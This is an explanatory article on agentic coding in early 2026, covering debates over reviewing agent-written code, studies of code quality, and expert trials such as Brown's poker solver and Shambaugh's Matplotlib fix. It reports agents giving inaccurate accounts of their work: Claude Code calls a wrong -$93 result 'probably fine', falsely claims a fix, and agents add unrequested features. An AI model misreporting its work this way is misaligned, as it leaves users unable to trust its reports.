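Some programmers had argued that a person has to write code to feel that its architecture is bad. Architecture is how a program is divided into parts and how those parts depend on each other. A programmer who has to edit nine files by hand to make a simple change can tell from the tedium that something is wrong. An agent can make the same edits in a minute, and its user may never notice the problem.

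Steinberger strongly disagreed. He wrote that after enough time with agents, he knew how long a job should take, and he grew suspicious when Codex failed to solve one at the first attempt. He then had the agent reorganise the code immediately, whereas he had once set aside whole days for cleaning up. This is a reasonable way to catch designs that slow the agent down, but it may miss a security hole or a duplicated function, which may not slow it down.

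His two partners on VibeTunnel knew his methods well but weren't persuaded. *VibeTunnel first anniversary* credits Zechner with 291 commits and Ronacher with 132, and with shaping the architecture. Ronacher wrote in December that he still reviewed a lot of code and had not managed to "give in to the machine". He had seen people succeed by giving in completely and didn't yet know what to make of it.

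Zechner (2026) gave the fullest reply in March, in *Thoughts on slowing the fuck down*. He argued that the problem is how fast small errors accumulate. Agents and people both make them, such as a useless method or a duplicate function, and each is harmless alone. A person can add only so many in a day, and eventually they cause enough trouble that somebody cleans them up. A group of agents can add thousands of lines in a few hours, and a person who has stopped reading the code doesn't notice the trouble building up.

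Zechner then explained why agents can't just repair the damage. Before changing a program, an agent has to search for the code that needs changing and for existing code it could reuse. The bigger the program, the more the search misses. The agent then duplicates code it missed, which makes the program bigger, so the next search misses more. By the time the agents visibly struggle, which is when Steinberger would become suspicious, the owner may have a program that neither people nor agents can fix, with tests that agents also wrote. Two people with agents could get a program into this state in weeks, while large companies take years.

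Zechner acknowledged that his evidence was anecdotal. He still gave agents plenty of tasks that weren't critical, didn't require understanding the whole system, and had results the agents could check themselves. But he advised programmers to write the architecture by hand and to let agents generate only as much code in a day as the programmers could review.

Doug Turnbull gave a small example of this kind of damage in *Write code* (2026). Before coffee one day, he had mentioned storing some data in the browser, although everything else went through a database. The agent preserved his mistake through every later change and kept adding code around it, until the code was, he guessed, three times as long as it needed to be. He discovered this by reading the code, and deleting parts of it also led him to a better architecture than he could reach by giving instructions in English.

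Mike Arnaldi built a tool for analysing the betting site Polymarket in two hours and reported that he had neither written nor reviewed any of the code. Matteo Collina, who chairs the technical steering committee of Node.js, answered him in *The Human in the Loop* (Adventures in Nodeland, 2026). Collina also gave most new work to AI first, including security fixes, but he reviewed every change. A security fix can pass all its tests and still leave another way in, so he checked whether it closed the hole. In his years of maintaining open-source projects, he had sometimes shipped contributions he didn't fully understand, and each time the bugs had been harder to fix later.

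Thorsten Ball took a position between them. In *Do you have to know every line of code your agent writes?*, he wrote that he usually knew in advance what the code should do and how he would test it. He tested ordinary and odd cases, with real data, fake data and no data, and tested more thoroughly where a fault would do more damage. He then made spot checks and ran through a short mental list: where the program stores its data, whether the change would block future changes, whether it is secure, and whether it touches anything he hadn't thought of. Ball works on Amp, so he has an interest in people trusting agents. But his list addresses much of Zechner's worry, because it directs the reading to decisions that are hard to reverse.

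This may be where many working programmers have ended up. *PR review when everyone has LLMs* (2026) recommended in September that teams read some of the code and understand the key parts. It was written by a programmer with about 18 years' experience who trusted the model's code more than his own for large parts of his work. Steinberger also looked at key parts, but only sometimes.

### Code for agents, and what is left for the designer

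Steinberger also wrote that he now organised his code so that agents could work in it efficiently, rather than so that he could find his way around it. He thought fighting the model's habits was usually a waste. When he wanted a document, he let the model choose the file name, because it would later look for the name it tended to pick. In January Ball suggested a related approach of treating a code base as an application that the agent uses and asking what tools the code base should offer.

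The two goals may not conflict much. According to *Maintainability in the age of coding agents*, clear boundaries between parts and a consistent architecture have always helped people, and limiting the scope of a change helps agents for the same reasons. Steinberger's documentation folders would also help a new colleague.

Written guidance for agents may also reduce the harm they do. *A Few Pages of Markdown* (2026) compared 273 open-source projects that had AI instruction files with 236 that had none, and associated the files with a smaller decline in quality after agents came into use. But the projects with files were also far more popular and more active beforehand, so their better results may come from better engineering in general.

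If code only has to suit agents, agents should work at least as well on code written by agents as on code written by humans. Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?*, using 1,377 programming tasks from four benchmarks. For each task, they removed the contents of certain functions from a real project and had an agent rewrite them. They kept the rewritten version only if it passed the project's existing tests. The agent then attempted the benchmark task twice, once starting from the human code and once from its own. They ran the experiment with Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and two Chinese models.

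The agents usually did worse on their own code. On the 406 tasks that all four models had in common, the success rate was lower in 12 of the 16 pairings of model and benchmark, higher in three, and the same in one. The largest drop was 13.1 percentage points, for the Chinese model GLM 4.7. On SWE-bench Verified, Sonnet 4.5 fell from 71.7% to 66.7%, while GPT-5 lost only a point. Success fell by an average of about 4 points for bug fixes and about 8 for refactoring, which means reorganising code without changing what it does. Each agent had only one attempt at each task, so the smaller differences may be chance, but chance is unlikely to explain the overall decline.

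The researchers also looked for the cause in the cases where only one version led to a solution. Small differences in how the code handled errors predicted which version would succeed, but the code's complexity and length did not. For example, a human's function might stop with an error on bad input where an agent's would quietly return an empty value. Such a fault passes the existing tests, would be easy to miss in a quick look, and causes trouble for whoever builds on the code next. Still, a second model that examined the failures traced only about a fifth of them to a difference in error handling.

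These results count against leaving code unread, but the agents in the experiment worked without a person to choose the structure, which Steinberger still did himself. He considered it hard to choose libraries and design the system, including how the parts communicate and what belongs on the server or on the user's device. Much of this took research and thought and was difficult to explain to a model.

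Zechner and Turnbull would leave the same decisions to a person, but they doubt that a person can keep making them well without working in the code. *Using AI agents in long-lived software projects* takes a position similar to Steinberger's. It argues that nobody needs to remember every line, but that a reviewer who doesn't really understand how data moves through the system is only rubber-stamping. Kent Beck, a veteran writer on software design, objected to writing a complete specification before any code, because this assumes that nothing learned while building will change the specification. Ball, who quoted him, thought this was even truer with agents. Steinberger learned by trying out the product after each change, which probably works better for discovering what users need than for finding dangerous dependencies between parts of a program.

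### Whether the practice carries over to teams

Steinberger worked alone, and he warned that committing everything to the main branch wouldn't work in a bigger team. In January he went further, telling Orosz that code reviews were dead and that pull requests should be called "prompt requests", since the instructions mattered more than the resulting code. Ronacher partly agreed. He had complained in December that a pull request didn't carry enough information to review AI-written code properly, and he wished he could see the prompts behind it.

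Code review was already working poorly. In *How to Kill the Code Review*, Ankit Jain (2026) described pull requests waiting for days and reviewers skimming 500-line changes because they had their own work to do. A veteran engineer had told him that code review only became universal around 2012 to 2014, so many teams had managed without it. In *Party of one for code review*, Beck thought the economics of review, already strained, had now broken completely because no human reviewer could keep up with an agent.

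Code review keeps colleagues in agreement as well as catching bugs, so better automatic tests could not fully replace it. Edward Yang, who blogs as ezyang (2025), described reviewing AI-written code that guarded against problems he thought it could ignore. He could have given his comments directly to Claude Code, but the engineer operating it disagreed with him about how much caution the code needed, and the two of them had to settle that. The programmer Glyph went further in *What Is Code Review For?* and argued that review between people is for sharing knowledge, not for catching bugs, which he would leave to automatic checks.

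Osmani, who has written a book on programming with AI, distinguished between solo developers and teams. Solo developers could rely on strong tests and a careful trial of the finished product. In a team, someone else may have to repair the program at two in the morning, and that person needs a colleague who can explain it. He cited the maintainers of the language OCaml, who rejected an AI-generated pull request of 13,000 lines because nobody had time to review so much code, not necessarily because the code was bad. Osmani also reported that incidents per pull request had risen about 24% as AI use spread, but he didn't explain how this was measured.

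Most of this burden falls on people who maintain open-source projects, because strangers can send them code. A developer working alone who doesn't read his code risks only his own project, unless he submits the code to someone else's. In *Agent Psychosis*, a post of 18 January, Ronacher complained of pull requests that took someone a minute to generate and would take him an hour to review. He admitted that he had sent such code to other people's projects himself.

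Agents can also do some of the reviewing. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the file-transfer project curl, wrote in *A human in control* (2026) that after people could find no more problems in a complicated change, AI reviewers often found one or two more and were usually right. He still kept the human reviewers. When he wrote *Agentic Code Review*, Osmani was using Claude Code or Codex to sort the pull requests to his open-source projects so that he could decide where to spend his attention.

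Ronacher observed, in a comment quoted in *Faulty Towers, vibe sickness, and the vibe bobsled*, that a team using agents could now keep making progress in situations where its members would previously have had to talk to each other. He declined to call this good or bad, but it is a warning sign if Yang is right about what review is for.

### What studies of agent-written code found

Several research groups have studied the quality of code that agents submit to public projects, but none separates code that a person had read from code that nobody had. The studies also mostly cover 2025, before Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 were released, so they test the worry about agent-written code in general rather than Steinberger's practice.

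The evidence on defects is better than critics might expect. In *Not All Agents Are Equal*, Kraishan (2026) examined 37,623 pull requests from December 2024 to July 2025, in projects with more than 100 GitHub stars (similar to bookmarks). He followed the merged ones for 90 days to see how often a later change reversed them.

| Who wrote the pull request | Merged pull requests followed | Reverted within 90 days | Median lines changed, all pull requests |
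|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 3,035 | 11.5% | 52 |
| OpenAI Codex | 17,756 | 6.1% | 63 |
| Claude Code | 267 | 10.5% | 495 |
| Cursor | 946 | 11.4% | 96 |
| GitHub Copilot | 2,094 | 12.5% | 76 |
| Devin | 2,185 | 14.5% | 61 |

Only Codex and Devin differed from humans by more than chance could explain. The result for Codex may support Steinberger's choice, but it may also reflect easier jobs, because users decide which jobs to give each agent. More than two-thirds of the agents' pull requests also came from projects outside the 810 that supplied the human ones. Kraishan detected reversals from the wording of later changes to the same file, so he would have missed rewrites that weren't described as reversals.

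He also searched the added code for patterns that often signal a security problem, such as a password written directly into the program. He found at least one in 2.9% of the agents' pull requests and 4.6% of the humans'. The rate for Claude Code was higher, at 9.5%, though this is based on only 241 pull requests. Its changes were also far larger than those of the other agents or the humans, and a larger change is more likely to contain at least one such pattern.

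The size of the pull requests probably also explains the review burden. Among pull requests with recorded reviews, Claude Code's waited a median of 12.6 hours for a first human review, compared with one to four hours for the other agents'. Copilot's received the most human reviews, an average of 3.6 each.

Files written by agents also received less maintenance. *To What Extent Does Agent-generated Code Require Maintenance?* (Sawada, Yamaguchi and colleagues, 2026) compared 508 files written by agents with 508 written by people in the same 100 projects, over each file's first six months. In the first month, the agents' files received about half as many changes. Bug fixes made up 11.7% of later changes to the agents' files, against 16.8% for the human files. People still made 83% of the changes to the agents' files. The researchers warned that low maintenance doesn't necessarily mean high quality,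 since developers may avoid code they find hard to understand, and some of the files may hardly be used.

The worst results concern complexity. *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* (Agarwal, He and Vasilescu, 2026) compared open-source projects before and after they began accepting agents' pull requests, using similar projects without agents to estimate what would have happened anyway. It matched 401 projects with no earlier sign of AI coding tools to 606 others, and 117 that already used AI in their code editors to 73 others, with data up to November 2025. After agents arrived, warnings from an automatic code checker rose by about 18% and a score for how hard the code is to understand rose by about 39%, even after adjusting for the size of the code base. Duplicated code barely changed, which is evidence against one part of Zechner's argument. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (2025), an earlier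 study of the AI code editor Cursor, used much the same method and, as Sawada and colleagues report, found rises of 30% in warnings and 41% in complexity.

The researchers behind the newer study conceded a concern that some of the difference appeared before projects started using agents. Perhaps the projects that adopted agents were already growing more complex. It's also unclear how much a complexity score matters in practice. *Factors Influencing the Quality of AI-Generated Code* (2026), a review of earlier research, noted that most studies infer maintainability from automatic measures such as complexity scores instead of observing anyone maintain the code. When Patel and colleagues observed agents building on existing code, the complexity of that code didn't predict where the agents failed. The researchers didn't test human programmers, who may find the extra complexity a much bigger problem,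 particularly if they have never read the code.

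## What expert programmers found when they tested it in January

Most research on agent-written code covers models older than Opus 4.5. In January 2026, the best evidence about the new model came from people who tested it on problems they knew well and described what happened, including what went wrong.

### Jaana Dogan's orchestrator

Jaana Dogan, the Google engineer whose claim spread widely at New Year, is responsible for the Gemini API, which lets other software use Google's models. On 3 January she posted on X that her team had been trying since the previous year to build distributed agent orchestrators. An orchestrator hands out work to several agents and tracks their progress, and a distributed one does this across more than one computer. The team had various options but hadn't agreed on one. She wrote that when she described the problem to Claude Code, "it generated what we built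 last year in an hour".

Her three-paragraph description contained no real details of Google's system because she couldn't share anything proprietary. Willison (2026) quoted her posts on his blog the next day, including her explanation that she was building "a toy version" on top of some existing ideas to evaluate Claude Code. She also wrote that the result wasn't perfect and she was still working on it.

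The first post attracted so much attention that Dogan clarified it on 4 January, according to The Decoder (2026). She explained that Google had built several versions of the system over the past year, each with tradeoffs, and that there was no clear winner. A coding agent prompted with the best surviving ideas can generate a decent toy version in about an hour, she said. Hers wasn't fit for production, but it was a useful starting point. The quality surprised her because Claude Code had made some good recommendations even though her prompt didn't go into design choices. She stressed that it takes years to learn what works in real products and to find patterns that last. Building is no longer that hard for someone with this knowledge, and she now found it "totally trivial" to build the same thing again without the old version's baggage.

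Google's engineers spent the year trying out several designs and disagreeing about them, while Claude Code took an hour to write a small version of the ideas that came out of that process. It is therefore meaningless to divide a working year by one hour and get a speedup of about 1,900 times for a single engineer, or even more for a team. A fairer comparison would be with the time Dogan would have needed to write the toy version by hand. She didn't give an estimate, but it was probably far less than a year.

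A toy orchestrator only has to work when its author tries it out, but a production system also has to handle a computer failing halfway through a job, two agents changing the same file, or an agent running all night at the company's expense. It has to keep customers' data separate, and engineers have to be able to repair it while people are using it. Few of these problems show up in an hour, and solving them usually takes much longer than writing the first working version.

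The Decoder put Dogan's clarification at the top of its article but kept the headline about one hour and one year. A post that Mowshowitz collected in his newsletter left out the clarification. Its writer was shocked that Google let its engineers use a rival's tool, not that Claude Code had done a year of a Google team's work in an hour. But Dogan had said that Google allowed Claude Code for open-source projects but not for internal work.

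Dogan's praise is still worth taking seriously because she works on Gemini, which competes with Anthropic's models. Asked when Gemini would reach this level, she said Google was working hard on both the model and the harness. She also said that in 2023 she had thought such tools were five years away.

### Noam Brown's poker solver

Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, spent six years of a PhD making poker bots. Over the holiday break he had Codex write an open-source solver for the river, the last round of betting in Texas hold'em, and he made another version with Claude Code to compare the two. A poker solver works out how often a player should bet, call or fold with each possible hand so that no opponent can exploit the pattern. Researchers already had good methods for this, and Brown knew them well.

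Both agents let him work much faster, but he felt he couldn't fully trust either. They made mistakes, then often treated them as unimportant and occasionally insisted that nothing was wrong.

In one debugging session, Brown asked Claude Code for the expected value of always folding when the player has $100 in the pot. He knew the answer was exactly -$100, because a player who folds loses whatever he has put in. Claude Code reported that its algorithm gave -$93. Brown pointed out that this was strange, hoping the agent would realise there was a bug. It replied that $93 was close to $100, so the result was probably fine.

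The bug involved blockers, the poker term for cards that one player holds and the opponent therefore can't. With five shared cards on the table, the remaining 47 cards make 1,081 possible two-card hands. Once one player holds two of those cards, the opponent can have only 990 hands. If a program skips the impossible hands but still divides by 1,081, its probabilities add up to only about 92%, so it would calculate the folding strategy's value as about -$92. Brown didn't describe the faulty calculation in detail, but this kind of error would explain his figure. When he told Claude Code to consider blockers, it acknowledged that the algorithm wasn't handling them properly.

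Brown had asked a question with an exact answer, so a result that was 7% off meant the program was miscounting hands. Every strategy it recommended depended on that count. The solver hadn't crashed, so the agent had no error message to work from. Someone who knew less about poker would probably have seen plausible strategies and concluded that the program worked.

Codex was not much better than Claude Code. It had different bugs, and Brown had to work through those too. He doubted that many other people could have finished the solver with these tools.

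The graphical interface was the most frustrating part. After a dozen exchanges, neither agent had produced what Brown wanted, though Claude Code's attempt was prettier. He had little experience with interfaces and accepted that he might have asked for something impossible. If so, he wished the agents had told him, as a human teammate would have. Instead they kept making broken versions or adding things he hadn't requested.

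Brown then asked both agents for an optimised version in C++, a language that programmers use when speed matters. Codex's ran six times as fast as Claude Code's, even after he had repeatedly prompted for further improvements. He thought he could have written a faster one himself. Finally, he asked for new algorithms that would solve river hands faster, and neither agent found any. He wasn't surprised, because this would take a human expert several months of research, and he thought the models weren't yet at that level.

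The sixfold difference calls for a little caution because Brown's employer makes Codex and the figure comes from one program and one user. But he criticized Codex's bugs about as harshly as Claude Code's, and he described the failures in enough detail to make his account believable.

### Zvi Mowshowitz's two projects

Mowshowitz writes a newsletter about AI and programs for his own use. His browser extension worked very well with Claude Code. On Substack, where he publishes, it builds a table of contents with working links, removes blank sections and tidies quoted text. It also copies finished posts to WordPress and X, and pastes posts from X into a draft as formatted quotations with links.

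Mowshowitz had tried to build the same extension with other tools. He got some of the main features working in the code editor Cursor with earlier models, but he had to read a lot of the code and fix it by hand, and then he got stuck. He got stuck again using Google's Antigravity with Gemini 3. With Claude Code and Opus 4.5, "suddenly everything started working", usually on the first or second try.

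This comparison is more useful than most from that month because the same person tried several tools on the same project. But Mowshowitz used Claude Code last, when he already had some working code and a better idea of what he wanted. He also changed the model and the harness together, so he couldn't tell how much each had contributed.

He estimated the extension saved him about ten minutes a day, or roughly 60 hours a year. He also admitted Claude Code was still reducing his visible output overall because he was spending so much time organising files and laying groundwork, though he expected that to change.

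The other project was a new version of Aikido, his old handicapping system, which estimates the odds in sporting contests. Claude Code did an amazing job of finding and downloading the data, which used to take him a lot of work, and he soon had something that "kind of worked". Then enough different things went wrong that he decided he couldn't just vibe code it. He blamed himself for not guiding the agent closely enough in a field so adversarial and sensitive to mistakes.

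In betting, errors too small to notice can lose money. An American bookmaker typically asks a customer to risk $110 to win $100, so the customer has to win 52.4% of such bets to break even. If a program puts a team's chance at 55% when it is really 50%, it will recommend a bet that loses $5 on average, while appearing to work normally. By contrast, when the browser extension makes a mistake, Mowshowitz immediately sees a broken link or a badly formatted quotation.

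He planned to recover the old program and its data from an old computer and have Claude work from them. Claude could then compare its answers with correct ones, much as Codex had the old TypeScript code to follow when it converted VibeTunnel.

### Scott Shambaugh's fifteen-year-old bug

Scott Shambaugh helps maintain Matplotlib, a free library for drawing charts in the programming language Python. People download it more than a billion times a year. In *Fifteen Years in Fifty Minutes*, a post on The Shamblog, he described how Claude Code solved the project's oldest open issue on 16 January. Three-dimensional scatter plots didn't work with logarithmic scales, on which equal steps along an axis multiply a value (1, 10, 100) instead of adding to it. Several people had tried and failed to fix the issue in the 15 years it had been open.

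To draw a 3D chart on a flat screen, the program has to work out where each point should appear. If an axis is logarithmic, it has to rescale the data first. Shambaugh knew this, but the rescaling might have to happen in dozens of places across about 20,000 lines of code, and a partial fix would show little visible progress. He was an expert on the 3D code but knew much less about how Matplotlib handled scales. He had once spent a full day on the problem without getting far, and he thought he would need at least another week of full-time work.

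Shambaugh gave the problem to Claude Code with Opus 4.5 on a whim. He told it what he knew and what needed to happen, had it make a plan, and let it work. After 20 minutes, it incorrectly reported that it had fixed the issue. He looked at the chart, replied that the rendering was wrong, and suggested that some transformations were still missing. Ten minutes later the chart still looked wrong, but it had changed enough that he could see progress. After four or five rounds, the chart was right.

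The fix required changes in about a dozen places. The hardest part to find was in a distant part of the code, where choosing a logarithmic scale automatically applied a transformation meant for flat charts, so the program stretched the data twice, and in the wrong direction. Shambaugh thought it would have taken him ages to find this.

The fifteen years in the title are how long the bug was open, and nobody worked on it for anywhere near that long. The fifty minutes also leave out the next few hours, which Shambaugh spent debugging, cleaning up and reorganising the code, partly by hand and partly with more prompts, before it was good enough to submit. If the clean-up took four hours and he would otherwise have needed a 40-hour week, Claude Code made him about eight times as fast. That is still impressive for a problem he couldn't easily solve himself, though the week is only his estimate.

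His account has better outside support than the other trials because the fix became part of a public product. Matplotlib's release note, *Non-linear scales on 3D axes*, describes the fix as resolving a long-standing issue and lists several other kinds of scale that now work too. Matplotlib released it in version 3.11.0 on 11 June (Matplotlib, 2026). Shambaugh wrote his post a few days later, and an earlier version was titled *AGI Happened on January 16, 2026*. By then he was delegating more and more work to models, but he said they still needed steering and made things up often enough that he had to check their facts.

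### Burke Holland's four apps

Burke Holland, a developer advocate at Microsoft who promotes its tools and helps programmers use them, was less worried about checking the code. In a post of 5 January, summarised in *Opus 4.5 is Going to Change Everything* (2026), he described four projects he had built with Opus 4.5 while understanding very little of the code.

The first project was a small Windows program that converts an image when the user right-clicks on it. Opus 4.5 also made its installer and a website for distributing it. Holland then built an app for recording the screen and editing the recordings, with tools for cropping, blurring and drawing shapes. A mobile app wrote captions for photos the user uploaded and scheduled them as Facebook posts. The last project read orders from emails, planned delivery routes and tracked driving time.

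The mobile app and the order tracker both stored their data with Firebase, Google's service for running the parts of an app that aren't on the user's device. According to another summary, *Opus 4.5 is not the normal AI agent experience* (2026), the agent set up Firebase from the command line, read its error logs and fixed the failing code. With earlier agents, Holland was used to getting tangled code and endlessly copying and pasting fixes. He still had to pass on some errors from Microsoft's Visual Studio that the agent couldn't see, and he decided what each app should do.

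Holland concluded that agents could absolutely replace developers. Three months earlier, he would have said that only someone who had never built anything substantial could believe this, as quoted in tbassetto's *How Claude Opus 4.5 Changed My View on AI's Ability to Replace Developers*. He wasn't sure people needed to review the agents' code at all, some of which was in Swift, a language he didn't know.

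Security was Holland's biggest concern. He was about 80% confident that his apps were secure, which is low for software that can post to someone's Facebook page or read their email. He used separate prompts to look for security holes, but the same model wrote and checked the code, and he couldn't easily tell whether it had missed something.

In *Opus 4.5 Custom Agent*, Holland also published his standing instructions for the model. He told it to assume that only models would write or maintain the code, to keep the structure flat and simple, and to prefer rewriting a whole file to making small edits. It also had to read current documentation before using any library, because its training was out of date, and run the available tests before returning the work. These instructions may well have helped, but Holland published them when the apps were new, so he had hardly tested whether a model could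 maintain the apps for long. Patel and colleagues later found that agents usually did worse when building on their own code than on human code.

The instructions list the model as "Claude Opus 4.5 (copilot)", which suggests that Holland ran it in GitHub Copilot, Microsoft's coding assistant, and not in Claude Code. His trial is therefore evidence about Opus 4.5 more than about Claude Code, and it is another reason to think the model mattered a great deal. Holland works on Copilot, according to Changelog's *Opus 4.5 changed everything* (2026), so he has an interest in the success of coding agents.

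### Known designs, visible mistakes and expert users

The agents did best when somebody had already worked out what to build. Dogan supplied ideas that had survived a year of trials. Brown got a working solver based on established methods, but nothing when he asked for new ones. Matplotlib's 2D charts already had logarithmic scales, so Shambaugh knew exactly how the 3D version should behave. Holland's apps were new, but they combined features that thousands of other apps have.

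Lalit Maganti ran into the same limit while building software for the SQLite database. In an April post that Willison excerpted, he described spending weeks following AI into architectural dead ends, with designs that felt productive at the time but later collapsed. He thought that implementation, unlike design, has a right answer, at least locally, because the code compiles and the tests pass. Dogan's experience suggests that the difference is less sharp, since Claude Code gave her good design advice, but she knew enough to recognise it as good.

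Agents also did better when mistakes were easy to see. Cherny's main tip for users that month was to give Claude a way to verify its own work. In *My personal tipping point* (2026), a programmer who wrote most of his code with agents in the week of 12 January describes spending 30 minutes adding a simple menu to a data-processing tool, using a library he had never tried before. He called the job "easy to describe and easy to verify". He might not have thought it worth doing without an agent, and the time saved on such jobs is hard to measure.

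Checks that the agent runs by itself save people time, but the agent can only run the checks it has. The solver's arithmetic ran without errors, and Claude Code didn't identify $93 as a sign of a bug even when Brown pointed it out. Claude Code also couldn't tell that Matplotlib's charts were wrong. Both projects succeeded because a person kept rejecting the agent's reports of success.

Dogan advised sceptics to test coding agents in a field where they were already experts, so that they could judge the results. This is a good way to find out what an agent can do, but the tester's expertise also makes the agent more successful. An expert writes a better description, notices when an answer is impossible, and can often suggest where to look. Brown's word "blockers" helped the agent more than any general request to check the code again would have. Someone without his knowledge would have given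 the agent less help and caught fewer of its errors.

However, the user doesn't need all the expertise that a task requires. Shambaugh had only half of what his fix required, and Claude Code supplied the rest. He only had to recognise a correct chart and then clean up the code. Brown was in a worse position with his interface, because he couldn't tell whether the agents were failing at a reasonable request or the request was unreasonable.

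### What self-published trials leave out

All five people chose their own tasks and decided afterwards to write about them. Shambaugh gave Claude Code his bug on a whim, and if it had failed after 50 minutes, he would probably have moved on without writing a post. Nobody knows how many maintainers gave it an equally old bug in January and didn't get a fix. Brown and Mowshowitz are more trustworthy because they reported failures, but they too wrote about projects that had turned out interesting enough to describe.

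None of the five also did the same task by hand, so every speedup depends on someone's guess about how long the task would have taken that way. Each result also comes from a single project, and a second attempt with the same prompt might have gone better or worse because agents don't produce the same code every time. Controlled experiments address these problems by timing people on comparable tasks with and without AI.

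Less famous users had more mixed results. One programmer who replied to Mowshowitz had been fairly unimpressed with Claude Code and reported again after eight more days. He was building a moderately complicated app with precise requirements. Claude Code could write an algorithm to process a complicated but well-specified set of data, and it could write the connections that carried a user's action through several parts of the app, but he couldn't rely on it to do both at once. Opus 4.5 helped him a lot with questions about libraries and architecture, but he was unsure whether handing over the coding saved him time on anything longer than a short project.

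He found that almost every change left unneeded code behind, such as an unused function or a guard against a situation that could never occur. If the agent tried three fixes for a bug, remnants of the failed ones stayed in the code. He also thought asking the agent to write tests first was a waste of time, because the tests were bad and took too long to fix. Another programmer agreed with most of this, but fixing 600 lines of the agent's tests had taken him much less time than writing them himself would have. A third usually found the agent's code correct and efficient but badly organised, and typically rewrote it at half the length.

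Programmers also disagreed about whether the model had improved at all. One user had noticed almost no change since August. Another, who worked on a million lines of TypeScript, replied that Opus 4.5 was considerably better than Sonnet 4.5. He said it read more of the code before acting and called nonexistent functions less often. He now used agents for 80% to 90% of his changes and found this worth the effort for the first time, though he still supervised the model fairly closely.

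## Configurations and extensions that users built

Karpathy had blamed his trouble with the new tools on a "skill issue", and in January many users looked for someone to copy. One asked publicly for the best guide to Claude Code, and the only useful reply Mowshowitz saw was to follow the people who made it. One of them, Boris Cherny, published his setup in the first days of the month. It was fairly plain compared with what some users had built.

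### Cherny's setup

Cherny ran several sessions in parallel and had Claude plan a change before it edited anything. He saved the instructions he used most often as commands, gave some jobs to subagents, and shared instruction files with his team. He also had Claude Code search Slack and post messages there, run queries in BigQuery (Google's service for analysing large amounts of data), and fetch error logs from Sentry, which records crashes. The team kept the settings for the Slack connection alongside the code so that everyone had the same connection.

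For very long jobs, Cherny made sure the result was checked. Sometimes he told Claude to verify its work with a second agent in the background, and sometimes he used a hook that ran the check whenever the agent stopped. He also used a plugin based on Geoffrey Huntley's "Ralph Wiggum" loop.

Cherny thought the most important part of the setup was giving Claude a way to verify its work, which he estimated improved the quality of the final result two to three times. He described no measurement, and it isn't obvious what twice the quality would mean for a program. But the advice is plausible. Noam Brown had to notice himself that his poker solver gave the wrong value for always folding, when a test requiring the answer to be exactly -$100 would have caught the bug.

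### The Ralph Wiggum loop

Huntley worked out his loop in February 2025 and published it that July. Its original form is one line of code that gives an agent a file of instructions, then gives it the same file again each time it stops. In the podcast interview *Inventing the Ralph Wiggum Loop*, Huntley said he named the loop after Ralph Wiggum, the boy in *The Simpsons*, because it was dumb, lovable and never gave up. "Ralph" is also slang for vomit, and he felt like vomiting when he thought about what the loop would do to programmers' jobs.

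Each round repeats the same instruction, but the agent starts with an empty context window and a project that the previous round has changed. It reads the specification, looks at what exists so far, does one unfinished piece and stops. In the next round, the agent knows about that piece only from the files. A job can therefore be much bigger than the context window without any compaction. Huntley found Opus very capable but a little forgetful when it had several goals, which is less of a problem when the agent has only one.

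He conceded that the method was incredibly inefficient, because the agent has to reread the whole specification every round. But he put the cost of running Sonnet 4.5 this way at $10.42 an hour, and argued that a fast-food worker would now earn more than a software developer whose only value was typing code. He left out the person who writes the specification and checks the result. He also treated an hour of the loop's output as equal to an hour of a developer's, which nobody had shown.

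Dex Horthy, whose company makes a product for coding agents, described one real job in *A Brief History of Ralph* (2026). In August 2025 a colleague complained that the code for their product's interface was messy. Horthy spent half an hour with Claude writing a document of coding standards, then another half hour improving it with the colleague, who knew the technology better. He then ran an agent in a loop with an instruction to make the code match the standards. Over six hours the agent wrote a plan, worked through it, and reported that it had finished.

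The team mostly liked the result but never merged it, because colleagues had kept changing the same files and the two versions soon conflicted. Horthy didn't report the cost, but loops with Anthropic's Sonnet model cost about $10.50 an hour at the time, so six hours would have cost about $63. He concluded that code had become cheap enough to throw away, and that it was easier to run the loop again on the current files than to repair the conflict. His company later switched to running such a loop once a night and merging one small improvement each morning.

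Horthy also described an experiment that failed. He wrote half a page about a productivity app he wanted, had one loop turn it into specifications and another build the app, and read neither the specifications nor the code. The app was bad, and when he went back to the specifications, he found they were "way off base". He concluded that the loop was the wrong tool for someone still working out what they wanted. A loop can also run for too long, which Huntley called overbaking. In one case, this added support for post-quantum cryptography that nobody had requested.

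The loop produced some large projects. Huntley used it to build a programming language called Cursed, first in C, then in Rust and finally in Zig, with a compiler written in Cursed itself. In August 2025 Horthy and a colleague left agents running in loops overnight, which produced six code bases and about 1,100 commits for a little under $800. These projects are good evidence that the loop can keep working for a long time, but not that people wanted to use the software.

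Anthropic released an official version of Ralph as a plugin in December. According to Anthropic's *Ralph Loop*, a hook stops the agent from ending the session and gives it the original prompt again. Horthy was disappointed. The plugin failed in cryptic ways unless he switched off permission prompts, and deleting its tracking file at the wrong moment broke Claude Code for the whole project. He also thought it missed the point of the technique, which was to divide the work among separate context windows rather than just keep the agent running. If the session never ends, its context window keeps filling. The plugin had nearly 200,000 installs by March 2026, so many people who tried "Ralph" that winter may not have tried the method Huntley described.

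### Superpowers

Jesse Vincent, a programmer, started using Claude Code on the day of its release in February 2025. It built far more than he asked for, so he ran an experiment, which he described in Open Source Ready's *Ep. #36, Managing AI Coding Agents with Jesse Vincent*. He repeatedly gave Claude the same request for a to-do list, changed the CLAUDE.md file between attempts, and kept every transcript and version of the code.

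With an empty file, Claude took about 15 seconds to produce a nice-looking to-do list app that lost the user's new items when the page reloaded. By the end of the experiment, the same request led to a five-phase project that took 25 minutes and cost about $20 in tokens.

In October 2025 Vincent turned what he had learned into Superpowers, a set of skills for Claude Code. At the launch, Willison explained in *Superpowers* that the skills' methods include red/green testing, in which the agent writes a test, confirms that it fails, and only then writes the code to make it pass. Vincent still uses the to-do list to check that the skills work.

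When a user asks for a to-do list, Claude is supposed to ask why they want it and what would make it special before writing any code. This conversation may take a few exchanges or most of a day, and it ends with a written description that includes what not to build. Claude then turns the description into a plan of tiny tasks. Under the planning skill, Claude is supposed to write the plan for a gifted engineer who knows nothing about the project, has poor taste and is easily distracted. Each task includes the files to change, a description of a successful result and as much of the finished code as possible. Writing the plan alone can take half an hour.

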